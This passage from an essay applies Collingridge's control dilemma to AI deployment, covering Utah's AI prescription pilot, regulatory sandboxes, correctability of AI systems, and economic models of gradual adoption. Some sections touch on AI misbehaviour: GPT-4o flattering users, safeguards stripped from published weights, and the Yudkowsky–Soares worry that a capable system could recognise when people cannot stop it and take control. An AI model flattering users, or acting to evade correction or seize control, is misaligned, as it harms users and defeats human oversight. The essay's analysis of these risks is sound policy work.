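The number of patients at each stage limits which mistakes physicians can find. Suppose physicians recognise every mistake they see. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients. If the mistake affects one patient in 1,000, the chance is under 10 per cent in the first 100 and only about 39 per cent in the first 500, so the AI would probably reach the last stage with the fault undetected. If physicians then checked 20 patients a week, they would need 50 weeks on average to find a case.

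That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it would be less so for stronger drugs, and Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Someone who has taken a drug for years may need to stop because of a new illness or another medicine, and an AI that misses this could do serious harm. A plan that works for acne can't simply be copied, because the number of cases physicians check should depend on how rare and how harmful the mistakes might be.

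Physicians who review prescriptions are also doing what Croy called evaluation, since they judge whether the AI chose well. Monitoring would have to include effects outside the prescriptions, such as whether patients stop having their skin examined by someone who might notice a different disease.

Unlike OpenAI's releases, the state's contract with the company grants permission that expires unless an extension is agreed. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), permission lasts twelve months from the day the company makes the AI available and notifies the state. The company has to persuade officials to continue the pilot after that, and they can decline if they have lost confidence in it. The agreement relaxes the state's rules only for the service described in the company's proposal, so the company could not rely on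 it to add other drugs.

The agreement can also end early if the law changes and the parties cannot agree on an amendment. Under its terms, the state does not endorse the company's use of AI, and patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under any law that the agreement does not waive. Ending the pilot would do patients little harm at present, because doctors still treat acne. It would do more harm if many patients came to rely on the cheaper service and clinics cut their appointments.

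### Who can order a change

The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) cite Collingridge in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* and present the Act as an answer to his dilemma. They point to its "regulatory sandboxes", in which a developer tries out a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The authority can suspend or end the trial if serious threats to health, safety or rights appear. The Act as passed in 2024 required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026, and Spain was the first to open one for high-risk systems.

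In a sandbox, someone with the power to stop a trial can watch the evidence closely while stopping is still easy. But sandboxes cover systems that are not yet on the market. GPT-4o did well in a small trial but went wrong in general use, and people became attached to it over many months. An authority would need similar powers after a system goes on sale to deal with either problem.

Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, reviews 72 works on AI, national independence and institutional learning, and asks what such powers would have to include. He calls the capacity "authoritative corrigibility" and bases it on research on accountability. Someone must be able to record evidence that a system is doing harm, and the evidence must reach a body responsible for the system. That body must give a reasoned response that others can review, and it must have the practical means to carry out its decisions.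 An advisory panel does not meet these requirements if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. A body that keeps a system after a complaint can meet them, as long as it gives its reasons and can still reverse its decision.

Tran adds that a workable alternative has to survive, and illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals. In one, a committee can order the hospital to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to run the service without it. In the other, switching systems would be easy, but nobody is obliged to consider the evidence against the current one. Both hospitals are stuck with their current systems, but Collingridge's advice to keep options open would help only the first. The second already has options and needs someone with a duty to use them.

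OpenAI met this standard fairly well after the April update but poorly before it. The people who decided on the launch heard the expert testers' doubts and set them aside, and nobody outside the company could have reviewed that decision. Tran argues that a supplier should not be the only judge of whether scrutiny is worthwhile. In Utah, the state can act on the evidence by refusing to renew the permission.

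Tran also proposes a way to check whether an alternative is real. A hospital that has moved its data to another system in a trial, kept staff who know how to run that system and set aside money for the change has better evidence than one with a list of other suppliers or a right to cancel its contract. These preparations cost money and may make the service less efficient in the short term. Tran's framework is still a proposal, and he found that published national indicators largely don't measure how correction works in practice.

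Rules about AI can also be mistaken. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that governments should treat them as provisional and include ways to revise them and roll them back from the start. This is very similar to Collingridge's remedy, though Paz does not cite him. He imagines a rule that requires audits of any AI system that makes important decisions about hiring or credit. Firms respond by splitting the decision among several smaller programs, each of which falls below the threshold. Every audit comes back clean while the combined system continues to discriminate. The example shows why a regulator would have to check who actually gets the jobs and loans, as well as whether firms comply.

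Easily revised rules also have drawbacks. A hospital will hesitate to spend money on meeting a standard that may change next year, and a firm that dislikes a rule may spend its money on getting it revised. A government could reduce both problems by deciding, when it makes a rule, on what date it will review the rule and which results it will look at.

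## When later correction is not enough

Collingridge's remedy costs money at the start and helps only if people can still correct a mistake when they find it. Some critics doubt that people who have given up forecasting can judge how much to spend on flexibility. Others point to technologies, including AI, where a mistake may be impossible to correct by the time anyone notices it, or where the owners cannot afford to correct it.

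### What flexibility is worth

A developer can't spend everything on finding and correcting errors, so someone has to decide how much to spend. Croy argued that Collingridge left developers no way to decide. The right amount depends on what monitoring will cost and how much damage the errors will do, but in 1908 nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor the air for exhaust gases, let alone estimate what it would cost. Croy found it ironic that the cost of flexibility is hardest to measure in a technology's early years, when Collingridge thought it was best to buy it.

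This objection is stronger for monitoring than for the other costs, because nobody can quote a price for monitoring an unknown harm, whereas a builder can quote one for small units. A country can keep general records of illness and death without knowing what they will reveal, but these tend to show a harm late and seldom identify its cause.

Croy also denied that flexible choices leave more options open. He argued that every decision closes some options and opens others, and that the number left is always practically infinite. People want more *useful* options, and he thought they needed a forecast to know which ones those would be. He was right that counting options is hopeless, but people can sometimes compare them without a forecast. In the invented power-station example, a company that has built three small units can still order the large station, but a company that has finished the large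 station cannot get its £1,200m back. Croy's point does hold for many other choices, such as a hospital's choice between two AI suppliers, where picking either one opens some options and closes others.

He went on to argue that in complete ignorance no path is better than any other, so a developer might as well choose at random or divide the money equally. But Collingridge's planner, though ignorant of the future, knows the equipment and how much money each plan puts at risk. That knowledge covers what the company might waste on the plant, but not the damage the plant might do to other people. Leaded petrol, for example, did enormous harm without requiring anything as large as a power station.

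Croy's last objection was that urgent goals can justify giving up flexibility, and his examples were the race to the moon, the search for a cure for AIDS and the rush to be first in a market. Genus and Stirling accept that climate change poses a serious problem of this kind for Collingridge, and that the cumulative effect of many small steps only partly answers it. But urgency does not always favour the big project, since the small power units produce electricity after two years and the large station after ten.

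Economists would answer Croy by bringing back probabilities. In the power-station example, the small units' extra £240m is the price of flexibility. If demand is low, growing by only 300 MW instead of 1,200 MW, the company can stop after three units and save £1,080m. The value of flexibility is therefore £1,080m multiplied by the chance of low demand, and the small units are the better choice if that chance is above about 22 per cent. At 10 per cent, flexibility is worth only £108m and the company should build the large station. At 50 per cent, it is worth £540m, more than twice its price.

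Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher derived a value of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered an irreversible development, such as flooding a valley, when better information is expected later. Even someone who cares only about expected value, and not about risk, should be more reluctant to go ahead than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) proves a related theorem. It defines an action as brittle if its results, weighted by their probability, fall far short of those of the alternatives, and shows that the action with the highest expected utility is the least brittle. *Choice of nuclear power investments under price uncertainty* (Gollier, Proult and colleagues, 2004) applies similar reasoning to a real version of the power-station problem, weighing the economies of scale of one large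 nuclear plant against the freedom to build smaller ones in sequence.

All this reasoning relies on a list of possible outcomes, which Collingridge thought planners did not have. In *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, Shachter (2013) tries to compensate for uncertainty that a model leaves out, but any allowance for surprises involves guessing how large they will be.

Croy also rejected Collingridge's earlier claim that people can judge flexibility from the system alone. He argued that people develop a technology to gain benefits that exceed the costs, not to have something flexible, and that whether flexibility helps with that depends on the world as well as the system. Croy is right on this point. The planner can learn the £240m premium from the builders, but the £1,080m saving is partly based on an assumption about demand, and the chance of low demand depends entirely on the world.

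The break-even figure does make the planner's task much easier. The planner only has to judge whether the chance of a large shortfall is above or below about one in five, rather than forecast demand. The record of earlier forecasts is evidence for that judgment. Collingridge thought people could learn from a class of similar decisions, so he could have accepted this limited use of probability without claiming to foresee the future of any one technology.

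Croy ended with a weaker rule, that developers should always include some easily corrected options among those they pursue. When they know little, they should try a variety of paths, and as their predictions improve, they will have better reasons to concentrate on one. This rule requires less foresight than Collingridge's but gives less protection, because a developer could follow it while putting most of its money into something inflexible.

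### Learning by use and learning by waiting

Even when the benefits of flexibility outweigh its drawbacks, releasing AI gradually helps only if people learn about the harm while they can still withdraw the AI. Two economic models imply different speeds of release.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

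Write *O* for what a sector produces with the old technology, *B* for what it produces with the new one and *D* for the damage the new one does after a disaster. The sector should switch when

*B* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*₀) + (*D* − *B*) ÷ (*ρ* − *g*₁)].

The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracketed term is the long-run loss from being stuck, where *ρ* is society's discount rate and *g*₀ and *g*₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

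Adoption should be gradual because *μ* falls with each uneventful year. If it starts at 20 per cent and *λ* is 10 per cent a year, ten such years reduce it to about 8 per cent. The least dangerous sectors switch first and others follow. The case for delay depends on *η*. As *η* approaches zero, the right side also approaches zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is more productive.

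The model also implies, surprisingly, that if damage rises with a technology's power, it can be better to adopt the technology more slowly when it is growing faster, because a disaster would be worse and a short delay gives up little compared with the long-run benefits. In the 2023 version, this holds only after a certain date, since faster growth also raises the immediate gain. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) specify that the damage must be large.

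Their case for caution assumes that society recognises the disaster as soon as it happens and that every sector that can switch back does so at once. In Collingridge's terms, the response time is zero. If people took years to notice the damage, the case for caution would be stronger, and it would be better to adopt the technology even more slowly.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his model people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. There are two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* in each, and if it is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The probability of harm is *μ*, and *δ* is the weight on the second period. If everyone adopts AI in the first period, society learns for certain whether it is harmful. When society can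 also undo adoption, the expected payoff from adopting everywhere is

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

which is positive if *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* ÷ (*d* + *δb*).

Suppose that *b* is 1, *d* is 3 and *δ* is 0.9. Without a chance to learn, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 33 per cent. With learning, the limit rises to 49 per cent. If the probability is 45 per cent, society expects to lose 0.35 in the first period, but the 55 per cent chance of finding that AI is safe and benefiting from it in the second period is worth 0.495.

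If society cannot undo adoption, the answer changes. The table gives the best share of AI adoption in the first period for the same invented values. (The figures come from maximising Gans's payoffs, because two of the formulas in his January 2024 draft do not match them.)

| Probability that AI is harmful | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
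| 35% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 100% | none |
| 60% | none | none |

At 35 per cent, AI would not be worth adopting without learning, but society should still try it on a limited scale, even if it can never reverse that limited adoption. At 45 per cent, society should adopt AI everywhere if it can reverse the decision, and otherwise not at all.

GPT-4o provides some evidence for each view of learning. OpenAI's tests and small trial missed the model's flattery, and wide use exposed it within days, as Gans would expect. But users took months to become attached to the model, and releasing a technology to more people does not reveal such slow harms any sooner.

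*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In the paper's model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator and may ignore some of the harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how much the technology can grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, it follows the path the regulator would have chosen. If it goes slower, it keeps the option to stop when bad news arrives, and in the model this never leaves society worse off on average.

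Under certain conditions, this is also the only policy with that guarantee which the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. It resembles gradual deployment, except that a regulator sets the pace. The regulator still has to estimate the probability that the technology is harmful and how harmful it would be. It does not have to name the harm, which could be smog, lead poisoning or dust, but the size of a harm that nobody has described is hard to estimate, for the reasons Collingridge gave.

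### Failures that nobody can undo

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. It can withdraw its own copy and warn users, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it, alter it or pass it on. In Gans's terms, this part of adoption cannot be undone, no matter how slowly the company moved before publishing the weights.

Publishing a model's weights also gives users a kind of flexibility. People attached to GPT-4o could have kept it if OpenAI had published its weights, and a hospital with its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw it. Outsiders can also inspect a published model for faults. A company can get some of the benefit of gradual release by offering the model as a service first and publishing the weights only after a long period of use. But during that period the company learns how the model behaves with safeguards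 in place, and people who download the weights can remove those safeguards.

Supporters of publication can reply that one more model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already public. This is a good argument in those cases, but it does not apply to the first model with a dangerous new ability, when the decision to publish matters most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raise a more extreme possibility in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers usually learn from failures. If a rocket explodes, they study the wreckage and build a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI researchers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but their methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, they argue, nobody will be left to try again.

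Dividing the work into stages does not remove this danger. If each new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster from which people cannot recover, the chance of such a disaster over fifty models is about 39 per cent. Smaller steps help only if they reduce the risk at each step by a larger factor than they increase the number of steps. Collingridge's calculation of the cost of a mistake also does not work here, because it assumes that somebody survives to apply the remedy.

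OpenAI answers that progress is continuous, so people learn from each system how to handle the next. Continuity makes the lessons more relevant, but there could still be a first system that people are unable to stop. Lessons from earlier systems would help only if the new one behaved the same way when people could no longer stop it. A capable enough system might recognise whether people could stop it. But Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that such a system would want to take control and would succeed, and evidence from weaker systems bears on both claims. Good behaviour so far is some evidence about the case that worries them, though it is weak.

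Collingridge's rule does not support a gradual release whose errors could be catastrophic. He wanted people to take only small steps, by which he meant steps whose failure they could tolerate. A first stage with few users is not small in this sense if its failure would be intolerable. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that regulators who controlled pollution late succeeded only because the environment withstood it without sudden collapses or irreversible damage. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, put safeguards in place before anything went wrong, and learned from small failures. AI developers who wanted to follow them would have to show in advance that a failure would stay small.

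### The industry behind the product

An AI company can replace a model in a day, but its data centres and contracts are harder to replace. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895bn in future spending commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17bn, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate, though revenue was growing by 47 per cent a quarter.

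AI computing has all four of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility to some degree. It needs a great deal of capital, specialised chips and large supplies of electricity, and developers may wait years for a site and a grid connection. The data centres are also large. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) that the computing equipment in the largest one can draw 946 megawatts, about four-fifths of the output of the invented 1,200 MW station.

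In one respect a data centre is much more flexible than a nuclear station. It contains thousands of similar machines, which can run an older model, a safer one or another customer's software, so the owner can easily correct a mistake about which model to run. It is much harder to correct an overestimate of demand for computing, or to respond to a discovery that companies ought to run fewer powerful models.

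The commitments also affect decisions about the product. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567m in the quarter. If withdrawing a model cost it a tenth of its revenue and its expenses stayed the same, the loss would quadruple to about $2.3bn. The engineers might restore the previous version overnight, but the control cost would include the lost sales. A company with unused computing power also has a reason to encourage more use, as electricity companies did in the hedging circle. The extra use would then make the original forecast look right.

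Competition makes restraint harder still. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The argument for dropping them is that a company that stops alone may not slow the technology, because its customers and researchers can move to rivals. If those rivals are less careful, the pause may leave everyone less safe. The counterargument is that a commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, and that if every company will stop only when the others do, none has to stop first.

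In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's central charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The conflict of interest they describe is real, but it does not refute the argument that a lone pause might achieve little. A rule binding every company would meet both concerns, and proposals to slow the whole field have begun to appear. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites two from that summer and autumn: the AI Futures Project's *How to Pace the US Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A national rule would still leave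 companies in other countries free to continue.

A company could also keep developing its models and stop releasing them. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this in November, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Many no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

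Internal use has advantages under Collingridge's rule. A model with a few thousand users can do less damage through bad advice than one with hundreds of millions, and the company can switch it off without a public protest. But fewer people are watching for mistakes, and all of them work for the company that would have to pay to correct those mistakes. A model that can break into other computers may also do harm outside the company, even if it is never sold. A company that uses the model to write its software and develop its next models will come to depend on it, and its own staff will find it hardest to give up.
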